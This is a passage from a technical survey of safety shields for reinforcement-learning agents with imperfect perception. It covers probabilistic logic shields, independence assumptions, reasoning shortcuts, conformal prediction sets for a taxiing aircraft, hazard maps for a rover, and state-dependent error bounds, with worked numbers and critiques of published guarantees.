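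The reweighting rule excludes an action only if P(safe|s, a) is exactly zero. The perception networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments end in a sigmoid function, whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so an uncertain fact never excludes an action. The agent therefore hardly ever gets stuck, but because the shield sets no limit λ on the risk of each action, it offers no counterpart to the bound 1 − (1 − λ)^H on the risk of a whole run.

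The guarantee also applies to safety as the program calculates it, which depends on the perception network. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.1 for an obstacle in front in situations where there is one 80% of the time. The calculated probability of a crash after accelerating is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so P(safe|s, accelerate) is 0.91 instead of 0.28. The shield then increases the original base policy's probability of accelerating from 0.500 to 0.502.

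With a different base policy, the shield can make the agent less safe than having no shield. Suppose the agent accelerates or turns right with equal probability. The true safety of these actions is 0.28 and 0.80, which averages 0.54. The shield uses estimates of 0.91 and 0.80, so it raises the probability of accelerating to 0.53, and the agent's true safety falls to 0.52. The theorem still holds, because the program's estimate of the agent's safety rises from 0.855 to 0.859.

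The shield uses only the current image, so an earlier one that clearly showed the obstacle would not help. Yang and colleagues point out that tracking a belief requires a model of the environment, which their method is meant to avoid.

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues present software for using probabilistic logic shields in MiniHack, a family of game environments, and write of "strong guarantees with respect to logical constraints". That description is accurate when the facts are certain and correct and the rules are exact. Unsafe actions then have zero probability, provided that the base policy gives some probability to a safe one. When the network makes errors, the theorem guarantees only an improvement in the program's estimate of safety.

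### Facts that are not independent

ProbLog treats the facts as independent unless the program specifies a connection between them. This assumption is harmless in the driving example, where each crash rule uses only one fact, but it matters when a rule combines several facts.

Yang and colleagues' program for a car-racing game counts accelerating as unsafe if there is grass on exactly one side of the car. Suppose a blurred image shows that the car is at one edge of the track, but not which edge. A perfectly calibrated network would output 0.5 for grass on each side. Accelerating is certain to be unsafe under the program's rule, but ProbLog treats the two outputs as independent and calculates the probability of grass on exactly one side as 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the image instead showed that there was grass on either both sides or neither, but not which, the network's outputs and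 ProbLog's result would be the same, although accelerating would be safe under the rule. Improving the calibration of each output can't solve this, because both outputs are already correct.

A similar error can occur in the Pac-Man game they also used. If a single ghost is equally likely to be in any of the four cells next to the agent, each cell has a 0.25 probability of containing it. Treating the cells as independent gives a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, that none of them contains a ghost, although one of them must.

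van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that models that make this assumption can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of facts. Some researchers had doubted that the assumption limits real systems. The proof shows that the limitation exists, but not how often a shield would encounter it. Training can make matters worse. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove that the usual loss functions push networks with independent outputs towards overconfidence.

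ProbLog can avoid the problem by letting a program list mutually exclusive alternatives. The perception network for the racing game could then output one distribution over four cases: grass on the left only, on the right only, on both sides, or on neither. This works well for a few facts, but ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations.

### Networks that learn the wrong concepts

Labelling every fact in every training image is expensive, so developers sometimes train a perception network only on the final answer and rely on the rules to make it learn the right facts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews one way this fails, called a reasoning shortcut, in which the network learns the wrong meaning for a fact but still produces the right answers.

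In one of their examples, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training labels state only whether it should stop. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light can still get every stop decision right, so its accuracy on this task does not reveal the error. The error becomes dangerous if the rules change, for example to let an emergency vehicle pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the road. The network would classify a pedestrian as a red light, and the rules would then permit the vehicle to drive on towards the pedestrian.

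A shield that used such a network would apply correct rules to the wrong facts. Marconato and colleagues report that these networks tend to be very confident even about facts they have learned incorrectly, so the network's probabilities would probably not reveal the error. One remedy, called bears, trains five to ten networks to solve the same task with different meanings for the facts, then averages their outputs so that the result is uncertain where the meanings differ. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) instead uses a handful of labelled examples to anchor each concept, and reports large improvements on several tasks, including one with real driving images.

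These remedies have been tried on prediction tasks but not on shields. Marconato and colleagues describe shortcuts as relatively underexplored in reinforcement learning, and none of the few studies they review on the topic tests a shield. In the closest one, an agent is rewarded for collecting a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door, so it can confuse the two objects without losing any reward. The confusion causes trouble only if the agent later reuses what it has learned in a task that treats the objects differently. It therefore appears that no one has measured how much shortcuts would weaken a probabilistic logic shield. Yang and colleagues trained their perception networks directly on the relevant facts, so their experiments don't address the question.

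### The rejection shield used for comparison

Yang and colleagues compare their method with a shield that Hunt, Fulton and colleagues describe in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). That shield uses an object detector to locate everything that matters for safety, then checks the proposed action against a controller model that a theorem prover has shown to be safe. If the action fails the check, the shield replaces it with a randomly chosen safe action.

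The proof allows for errors in perception, provided that every detected position is within a known distance of the true one. If the detector places an obstacle 50 metres away and can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the controller must be able to stop within 48 metres. Hunt and colleagues also assume that the models of the agent and its environment are correct and that a safe action is always available. Under these assumptions, the agent never enters an unsafe state. This guarantee is much stronger than a relative improvement in safety, but it no longer holds if a single reading falls outside the permitted error or the detector misses an obstacle.

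They tested the shield in four simple simulated environments, including adaptive cruise control. The detector was trained on synthetic images, made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, took between about 3,700 and 14,000 unsafe actions per environment without the shield and none with it. The shielded agent's final reward was similar to the unshielded agent's in three environments and much higher in cruise control (967 against 529).

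Yang and colleagues describe Hunt and colleagues' shield as assuming perfect sensors, although the original allows a bounded error. They also describe the agent as drawing actions from its policy until the shield accepts one, whereas in the original it receives a random safe action. Most importantly, they gave both shields the same local sensors and simple rules, so the comparison shows which shield makes better use of an incomplete safety model and does not test the guarantee that Hunt and colleagues proved.

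### Measured results

The experiments used three games, each in two versions. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move like ghosts. In Car Racing, the agent has to stay off the grass. Yang and colleagues trained every agent for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. They counted safety violations throughout training and scaled the counts to between 0 and 1.

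They report that, with noisy sensors, their method had 51.3% fewer violations than unshielded PPO and 24.5% fewer than the rejection shield, and earned slightly more reward than either. These percentages seem closer to differences between the scaled scores than to relative reductions. Averaging the published scores over the six versions gives the following results.

| Method | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
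|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 0.78 (no sensors) | 0.78 (no sensors) |
| Rejection shield | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Probabilistic logic shield | 0.34 | 0.33 |

By these averages, the probabilistic shield with noisy sensors reduced violations by 58% relative to PPO and by 41% relative to the rejection shield. But neither shield did worse with noisy sensors than with perfect ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the method handles unreliable perception.

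The "noisy" sensors were neural networks with more than 99% accuracy on a validation set of 100 examples. Even a network that classified all 100 correctly could have an error rate of up to 3.6% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval), but the method's results suggest that perception errors were not the main cause of violations. The rejection shield, which requires sensor values to be rounded to 0 or 1, had about as many violations when the sensors were perfect and needed no rounding. Yang and colleagues argue that rounding harms safety, but their figures do not support this as the main explanation for the violations.

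Much of the advantage came from Car Racing, where the sensors detect nearby grass but not the car's speed or inertia. The rejection shield followed these incomplete sensors strictly, and Yang and colleagues calculated that it caused 18% more violations than PPO even with perfect readings. The probabilistic shield reduced violations by 50.2%. The results were much closer in Pacman. In the one-ghost version, the probabilistic shield's score of 0.65 corresponds to roughly 4,500 violations during training, so the agent was still far from safe. In the simplest version of Stars, with noisy sensors, the rejection shield scored 0.00 and the probabilistic shield scored 0.01.

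The safety loss contributed a large part of the improvement. With noisy sensors, the average violation score was 0.49 with the shielded policy gradient alone, 0.55 with the safety gradient alone, and 0.33 with both. The weight w also has to be chosen carefully. Yang and colleagues chose the value that gave the fewest violations for each version of each game, usually between 0.1 and 1. With w = 5, the agent on the curlier racetrack had a violation score of 0.77, compared with 0.55 for PPO.

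Looking further ahead can improve safety but makes the circuit grow rapidly. To look two steps ahead in Pacman, the program assumes that the agent does nothing after its first action and that ghosts may move to any neighbouring cell. Yang and colleagues measured the following computational requirements and results.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (s) | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
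| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not reported |

A second step of look-ahead removes about a fifth of the violations, but a fourth step makes the circuit 45 times larger than it is with three. Evaluating the larger circuit takes 27 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would cover about 380 metres.

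### Shields for several agents

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent in a group its own shield. They also adapt the method to Q-learning, in which an agent learns the long-term value of each action instead of adjusting its policy directly. Their version adds the safety loss to the usual Q-learning loss.

Chatterji and Acar prove that the agents' shielded policies are together at least as safe as the base policies, but each agent's safety is measured by its own program. The result therefore has the same limits as the original theorem, and they note that it does not guarantee safety at each step. It also may not prevent accidents that arise from the agents' combined choices. For example, two cars may each follow their own rules by swerving away from an obstacle and then collide in the same free lane.

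The experiments use "safety" broadly, to include following a social norm. In Stag-Hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone receives a penalty, while hunting a hare brings a small, certain reward. Unshielded agents settled on hunting hares and earned about 2 points per step. A shield that forbade hunting hares left agents no action except hunting the stag, so they necessarily earned 5. A more demanding shield had a target of 60% stag and 40% hare, and its agents reached about 58% stag.

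That shield measured how far an agent's past actions had departed from the intended mixture. The program could calculate this exactly from the record of play, so the experiment did not test a network's perception. In other games, shielding some of the agents also made unshielded agents more cooperative, especially when the agents shared neural network parameters.

### Shielding longer behaviours

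An action can be safe now and still lead to danger later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this without rapidly growing circuits. The agent chooses among options rather than single actions. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left".

Ascari and colleagues define the safety of an option o as the average, over all the ways it might unfold, of the product of the safety probabilities at each step. If every step of a ten-step option has a safety probability of 0.99, the option's safety is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. They write this in a form that an agent can learn from experience. If q(s′) is the probability that the option ends on reaching s′, then

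P(safe|s, o) = average of P(safe|s, a) · [q(s′) + (1 − q(s′)) · P(safe|s′, o)].

The average is over the option's next action a and the resulting state s′. After each step, a safety critic moves its estimate for s towards the value on the right-hand side, using its current estimate for s′. The ordinary shield already supplies P(safe|s, a), so the critic needs no model of the environment. The agent then reweights options by the same rule that Yang and colleagues use for actions.

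If every option ends within N steps, applying the equation exactly gives a unique solution after at most N rounds. This theorem shows that each option's safety is well defined. It does not bound the agent's risk or the error of a critic that learns from a finite number of steps. An agent that strongly prefers a dangerous option will still choose it most of the time, just as the agent in the driving example kept accelerating.

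The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. During school time, pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of carrying out the new one. Averaged over ten seeds, the agent with option shielding had 75% fewer violations on this map than the agent with the one-step shield when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when the critic had learned beforehand. Both agents eventually reached the goal by a nearly optimal route. On the larger map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

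Ascari and colleagues assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors were noise-free. Multiplying the safety probabilities is harder to justify if a network repeats the same mistake across successive images. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a single fault makes all ten steps of an option unsafe, and otherwise every step is safe. The option is safe with probability 0.9, but the product of the ten step probabilities is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A one-step option that is safe with probability 0.5 would then appear safer.

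## Shields that act on conformal prediction sets

A probabilistic logic shield assumes that the network's probabilities are correct, but conformal prediction does not. Conformal prediction uses the network's performance on held-out images to turn each output into a set of candidate states, sized so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability. A shield can then allow only the actions that are safe in every state of the set. Scarbro and colleagues built such a shield for the taxiing aircraft, but the probability that a set contains the true state does not automatically apply to the safety of the aircraft's actions.

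### Building a prediction set

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Developers set aside n labelled images that played no part in training. For each image x with true state s, they calculate a score that is high when the network did badly. A common choice is

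score(x, s) = 1 − f(s|x),

where f(s|x) is the probability that the network gives to s. They sort the n scores and find q, the k-th smallest, with

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For a new image, the prediction set contains every state whose score is at most q, which means every state with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are ten calibration images and α = 0.2. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.93. k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so q is the ninth score, 0.70, and a state needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. If the network gives a new image 0.60 for far right, 0.35 for far left and 0.05 for all other states combined, the set contains far right and far left.

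The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. It is at most q if it takes one of the lowest nine places, which has probability 9/11, or about 0.82. Using n instead of n + 1 would have selected the eighth score and reduced the coverage to 8/11, or about 0.73. It would also have raised the threshold to 0.55, which would have excluded "far left" from the set.

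*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the correction as adding an infinite score to the list of calibration scores. If there are too few images for the chosen α, q is infinite and the set contains every state. For 99% coverage, a finite q requires at least 99 calibration images.

This argument does not require the network to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise used as scores would give valid coverage, although the sets would then be random collections of states and useless to a shield.

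The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration images, so the true coverage for one fixed calibration set may be somewhat higher or lower than 1 − α. With 825 images and a target of 99%, the true coverage is between about 98.3% and 99.6% for 95% of calibration sets, according to the formula from Angelopoulos and Bates.

### Allowing only what every candidate state allows

Scarbro and colleagues first compute a perfect-perception shield with an absolute limit λ. When the network outputs a prediction set, their conformal shield allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield allows it in every state of that set.

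In the example, the set contains far right and far left. If the aircraft points straight ahead in both states, then with λ = 0.2 and the same lookahead as before, a left turn is allowed only from the far right (risk 0.13) and a right turn only from the far left. Going straight has a risk of about 0.16 in either state, so it is the only action the shield permits. The aircraft stays near the edge, but it avoids the turn that would take it off the taxiway and may get a clearer image at the next step.

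With λ = 0.15, going straight would be forbidden too. Each state would still allow one turn, but not the same one, so the aircraft would have no action allowed in both states. A conformal shield can therefore block every action when a shield given the true state would not.

If the network is so uncertain about an image that no state's probability reaches 0.30, the prediction set is empty. Read literally, the shield's rule then allows every action, because the set contains no state in which an action is forbidden. An implementation has to handle this case separately or use a method that always includes the most likely state.

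The construction needs a model of the aircraft's motion but no observation model, and it works with any perfect-perception shield. The number of possible sets doubles with each added state, reaching 32,767 non-empty sets for 15 states, so Scarbro and colleagues suggest computing the shield only for sets that occur. The shield uses only the current image, so it cannot use earlier images to rule out candidate states as a belief-tracking shield can.

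### The missing guarantee

If the prediction set contains the true state s, every action a that the shield allows has risk(s, a) ≤ λ. Since the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, it is tempting to conclude that

P[risk(s, a) ≤ λ] ≥ 1 − α.

Scarbro and colleagues aim to guarantee this property, which they call local safety, but do not establish it. The probability must be over the images that the shielded aircraft encounters, even under the most dangerous policy the shield permits. The calibration data instead come from an unshielded aircraft that chooses its actions at random. The two aircraft visit different states, so their images are not exchangeable. Scarbro and Mangal later give this closed-loop shift as a reason to model each state's error rates separately.

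Scarbro and colleagues presented local safety as a theorem in the first version of their paper, in June 2025, but only as an aim in a revision the following month. The theorem claimed that the bound held for every state of the model. Conformal coverage is an average over states, so it could not support that claim even with ideal calibration data. In the revision, they propose collecting new calibration data from the shielded aircraft, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. Other methods for handling violations of exchangeability change the error bounds themselves.

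Local safety would also be a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it concerns a single action and risk(s, a) assumes that the agent will know the true state perfectly from then on. For example, after turning in from the edge, the aircraft has to straighten up. If the network misestimates the heading and the aircraft turns further in the same direction, it rotates too far and fails. The risk of 0.13 for the first turn does not include this possibility.

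The errors accumulate over a whole run. If each set misses the true state with probability 0.005, the probability of at least one miss in 30 steps can be as high as 15%. Even without any misses, the perfect-perception bound for λ = 0.1 allows a failure probability of up to 96% over 30 steps. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

Getting stuck can raise the error rate among the actions the aircraft does take. Suppose 1% of all prediction sets exclude the true state and the shield allows no action for half of the images. If all the errors fall in the other half, 2% of the aircraft's actions rest on a set that excludes its true state.

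### When average coverage hides danger

Suppose that a network's prediction sets contain the true state in 99.9% of ordinary frames, which make up 98% of the total, but in only 55% of the dangerous remainder. The average coverage is

0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.55 ≈ 0.99.

The sets meet a 99% coverage target on average, but they miss the true state in almost half of the dangerous frames, where a mistake matters most. Of every 100,000 frames, 2,000 are dangerous, and these account for 900 of the 998 misses. If a new policy made dangerous frames ten times as common, average coverage would fall to 91% even with the same network.

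The choice of score affects this imbalance. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score used above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. Scarbro and colleagues' implementation uses this score. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the network's probabilities from the most likely state downwards until it reaches the true state. This usually spreads the misses more evenly across groups but does not guarantee a minimum coverage for each one.

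Class-conditional calibration does. Developers sort the calibration images by true state and calculate a separate q for each state. A candidate state enters the set if its score is at most its own q. The guarantee becomes

P(s is in the set | the true state is s) ≥ 1 − α for every s.

A closed-loop shift does not affect this guarantee, for the same reason that it does not affect the rows of a confusion matrix.

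The drawback is the amount of data required. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) notes that each class needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration points, because the method always includes a class with fewer in the prediction set. For the 15 states of the taxiing model, the minimum is as follows.

| Coverage for every state | Images per state | Images in total |
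|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 285 |
| 99% | 99 | 1,485 |
| 99.5% | 199 | 2,985 |

The taxiing study had 825 calibration images, an average of 55 per state, which is enough for 95% coverage of each state but not for 99%. If every state had too few images, each prediction set would contain all 15 states. No command is safe in all of them, so the aircraft would be stuck from the start. Even with the minimum number of images, q is the score of the worst calibration image for that state, so one unusual image can make the sets much larger.

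Class-conditional calibration can't help if the dangerous frames differ from the others in something besides the state. If glare causes the misses, far-left images with glare may have poor coverage even though far-left images as a whole meet the target. Developers can calibrate separately for images with glare, but they must identify this group beforehand and collect enough examples. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that coverage generally can't be guaranteed for every individual input. They recommend measuring coverage in separate groups and reporting the lowest figure.

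### The taxiing experiment

Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images by placing a simulated robot at random positions on the taxiway. They used 60% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing, and kept the categories balanced across the four parts. Because the calibration images came from random placements, they match neither the images from runs of a random policy nor those from runs of a shielded aircraft.

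The evaluation combined coverage levels of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995 with shield limits of λ = 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It included three agents for each of the nine combinations: one that chose the most dangerous sequence of allowed actions, one that chose among the allowed actions at random, and one that always chose the safest allowed action.

They calculated how runs would end instead of driving the aircraft through many of them. They first counted how often each prediction set appeared for each true state in the test images. They then combined these frequencies with the known dynamics and used PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, to calculate the probability that a run of 1 to 30 steps would fail, get stuck, or succeed by lasting the full number of steps. Because the frequencies are specific to each state, the calculation accounts for how the shield changes which states the aircraft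 visits.

The baseline applied a shield designed for perfect perception to the network's single best estimate of the state. This shield allowed at least one action in every state, so the baseline was never left without an action.

| Coverage | Failure compared with baseline | Getting stuck | Success compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Generally lower | Less likely than at higher coverage | Higher |
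| 0.99 or 0.995 | Lower | Very likely | Lower |

Higher coverage reduced failures partly by stopping the aircraft before it could fail. It produced larger prediction sets, which contain more states that can rule out an action, so the shield more often blocked every action. Coverage of 0.95 was more useful than the highest level, at least for an aircraft that has to complete its journey, because the shield removed enough dangerous actions to improve success without stopping too many runs.

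Similarly, a stricter λ generally made the aircraft more likely to get stuck, which reduced both failure and success. At 0.95 coverage, however, stuck runs increased only slightly and failures still fell, so here the stricter limit was removing unsafe actions and not just ending runs early. Scarbro and colleagues ended a run when the aircraft got stuck and did not model what it would do next.

PRISM's results are exact for the model, but the model is estimated from only 825 test images, or about 55 per state. If a prediction set never appeared for some state, the model assigns it zero probability in that state, although a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for zero cases out of 55 extends to 6.5%.

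### Conformal hazard maps in COPPOL

In *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (2025, presented at a conference in March 2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues apply conformal methods to a map instead of a single state. Their system, COPPOL, plans a rover's route across a satellite image. A neural network, a U-Net, gives each pixel a probability of being hazardous. COPPOL marks every pixel whose probability is at least a threshold t, and a reinforcement learner learns to reach a goal while avoiding the marked area.

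To choose t, COPPOL uses N labelled calibration images. Let L(t) be the share of an image's hazardous pixels that the map misses, with L(t) = 0 if the image has no hazards, and let R(t) be the average of L(t) over the N images. The method, called conformal risk control, chooses the highest t for which

[N · R(t) + 1] / (N + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for one more image in which the map misses every hazard. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average miss rate on those images can be at most 9/99, or about 9.1%. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the expected share of hazardous pixels missed in a new image is at most α.

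This guarantee has an advantage over the one that Scarbro and colleagues sought, because the rover's actions do not change the satellite image and so its policy cannot break exchangeability between images. But the policy determines which pixels the rover crosses. A missed hazard looks like open ground on the map, and if it offers a shortcut, the rover may head straight for it. Small hazards also add little to the average miss rate. Missing a 50-pixel crater in an image with 5,000 hazardous pixels adds only one percentage point to that image's miss rate, even if the crater lies on the route.

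COPPOL is not strictly a shield, because the map informs the agent and changes its reward but does not restrict its actions, either during training or afterwards. The agent sees the map either as an overlay on the satellite image or through measurements such as its distance from the nearest marked hazard. It loses 1.05 points for entering a marked pixel. For any other move, it earns 0.95 if the rover gets closer to the goal and loses 1.05 if the rover gets further away. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of 50. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to go around hazards, because two extra steps for a detour lower its total reward by 0.10 before discounting, while crossing a marked pixel instead of a clear one lowers it by 2.

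Bethell and colleagues tested two conformal methods, risk control and MC-CP, which combines conformal prediction with Monte Carlo dropout. They used images of lunar craters and of bodies of water. In the table, "found" is the share of hazardous pixels that the map marked, and "precision" is the share of marked pixels that were hazardous.

| Method | Craters found | Crater precision | Water found | Water precision |
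|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| U-Net with dropout | 6.2% | 48.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Conformal risk control | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| MC-CP | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

On the lunar images, MC-CP found more than six times as many hazardous pixels as the plain U-Net, but also raised many false alarms. It found 80% of the craters, compared with 60% for the U-Net. But conformal risk control missed 57% of the hazardous pixels. That is consistent with the guarantee only if α was about 0.57 or higher, and Bethell and colleagues do not state the value they used. If α was much lower, the guarantee did not hold on the test images.

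The rover nevertheless behaved more safely with the conformal maps. In one lunar environment, agents that used the ordinary maps spent about a third of their training time inside real hazards. Risk control reduced this to a fifth, and MC-CP reduced it to less than a tenth. The average distance to the nearest crater rose from about 6 pixels to 8. Whichever of the four kinds of map they used, agents eventually reached the goal almost every time and earned similar rewards, so the false alarms did little harm to their performance.

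Bethell and colleagues also describe COPPOL as robust to distribution shift. They tested this by adding random noise to the distances that the agent received, including its distances from the goal and the nearest marked hazard, and the agents with conformal maps remained safer than the others. However, they added the noise after the U-Net had processed the image, so the test shows that the extra margin around hazards helps an agent with imprecise measurements, but not whether the map would still identify enough hazards after a deployment shift such as a change in lighting or terrain.

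## Keeping error bounds valid when the shield changes what the agent sees

The closed-loop shift that undermines the conformal shield's guarantee affects any error bound that depends on how often the agent visits each state. The bound influences which actions the shield blocks, blocking actions changes which states the agent visits, and the bound may be wrong for those states.

### A shield that undermines its own bound

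Suppose an aircraft is always in one of two states, near the centreline or near the edge. The network's prediction sets contain the true state for 99% of images from the centre and 80% of images from the edge. At each step, the aircraft drifts from the centre to the edge with probability 0.1. Without a shield, it returns from the edge with probability 0.9, so in the long run it spends 10% of its time there. The average coverage is

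0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971.

Now add a shield. Many images from the edge produce a set that contains both states, and the shield then allows only commands that are safe in both. This rules out the sharp turn back towards the centre, so the probability of returning falls to 0.1. The aircraft now spends half its time at the edge, and the coverage is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.895.

The shield's caution has raised the share of images with a wrong set from 2.9% to 10.5%, although every Z(o|s) is unchanged. A different shield might have improved coverage by keeping the aircraft away from the edge, but we can't tell from images collected without a shield whether a given shield will improve coverage or worsen it.

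Class-conditional calibration would avoid the problem in this example, but it is harder when position and heading vary continuously. It also bounds the error for each image separately, not across all the images in a run.

### Calibrating on the worst view of each room

One solution is to measure the error in a way that the policy cannot affect. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot walking through rooms with chairs. A pre-trained network, 3DETR, draws a box around each chair it detects, but some boxes are too small or in the wrong place, so the method enlarges every box by a distance q on each side.

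To choose q, Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms. For each room, they found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes cover every visible chair from every viewpoint. That enlargement is the room's score, and q is a high quantile of the 400 scores. Because each score reflects the worst viewpoint, it doesn't matter which viewpoints the robot later chooses.

In a new room from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, the enlarged boxes cover all visible chairs from every viewpoint with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms. The robot's planner stays out of the boxes and treats hidden areas as possibly occupied, so the probability of a collision during the whole run is at most α. The collision bound applies to any policy that obeys the planner's safety check, including one that is still learning.

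The guarantee also lets the robot combine its views safely. If every box contains the chair, so does the area where the boxes overlap. The robot can keep only that area and recover much of the space lost to the enlargement. If the bound held for only 99% of individual images, keeping only the overlap would be dangerous, because a single bad image could remove part of a real chair from the map.

In practice, "every viewpoint" means 2,000 sampled positions. The planner uses the same positions, but the robot may take images between them, where the method assumes the error is similar. The method also assumes that the obstacles do not move.

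The main drawback is that the robot has less free space to move through. For α = 0.15, the required enlargement was 0.75 metres in a room 8 metres square, while a baseline that averaged the error over viewpoints needed only 0.05 metres. In tests with a real robot, some passages were about 1.8 metres wide, and the enlargement left only about 0.4 metres of that free. Retraining the network on similar rooms can reduce the enlargement, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for each purpose, q was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of tests. With 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration, q rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

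The amount of data also limits how small α can be. The 400 rooms provide 800,000 views but only 400 independent scores. Even if q were the largest of these scores, α could not be set below about 1.1% at 99% confidence.

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions. With real chairs, it completed 27 of 30 runs safely, while the averaged baseline collided in half of its runs. Three failures in 30 are consistent with the 15% limit but do not confirm it, because the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval extends from 2% to 27%.

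Dixit and colleagues also varied α and counted the runs in which the robot mistook part of a chair for free space at any point. At every α, their method stayed within the limit and the averaged baseline exceeded it. This comparison does not isolate the effect of closed-loop shift, because the baseline limits the average error per view, while a run counts as a failure after a single error. If 15% of views were wrong independently, a run with 20 views would contain at least one error 96% of the time, even without any shift.

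A second experiment by Dixit and colleagues comes closer to isolating the shift because it changed only the planner, making it head more directly for the goal. The baseline's share of runs with a perception error rose from 54% to 64%, though with about 100 rooms per setting, this difference could be chance. Its collisions fell from 14% to 2%, although the paper describes greater shift as leading to more collisions. A perception error causes a crash only if the robot enters the affected area, so a policy can cause more perception errors and still have fewer collisions.

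### Bounds that vary across the state space

A single bound on perception error has to be large enough for the states where the network does worst, so it restricts the agent everywhere. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into M regions and give each its own bound. They record the largest perception error in each region during every calibration run, then use these errors to calculate a conformal bound for each region with miscoverage α/M. By the union bound, all the errors in a new run stay within their regional bounds with probability at least 1 − α.

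The reachable sets calculated from these bounds contain every state the system could be in at each step. If no reachable set includes an unsafe state, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Smaller error bounds give smaller reachable sets, and errors early in the run matter most because their effects accumulate. An optimisation algorithm therefore chooses the region boundaries to keep the bounds small in the regions the system visits often and early.

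The test system was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, here 1.8 units wide. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the controller received the true velocity. With seven regions, the largest reachable set over 90 steps had a size of 0.115, compared with 0.225 for a method whose bounds varied over time instead. The boundaries had to be chosen well, since five regions of equal width gave a largest set of 0.520.

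*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to two-dimensional regions and lets α be divided unequally among them. It also tests the method on a model racing car that uses laser measurements to steer around a corner. In the table, "size" is summed over all time steps, and "coverage" is the share of test runs that stayed within the error bounds, with a target of 95%.

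| System and type of bound | Size of reachable sets | Coverage | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, by state | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain Car, by time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car, by state | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 |

The reachable sets shrank by 21% for Mountain Car but only 0.5% for the racing car, although the racing car's state-based bounds also had higher coverage. Mountain Car needed extra computing time because a reachable set can straddle several regions, and the software then has to analyse each possibility separately.

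These bounds are less sensitive to closed-loop shift than a single average, because visiting a difficult region more often does not change the error at each point inside it. The shift can still affect them, because each score is the largest error during a run's time in the region and so depends on how long the run stays there. If 1% of images in a region have an error above some bound, independently of one another, the probability that a run exceeds the bound is 5% when it spends 5 steps there and 39% when it spends 50.

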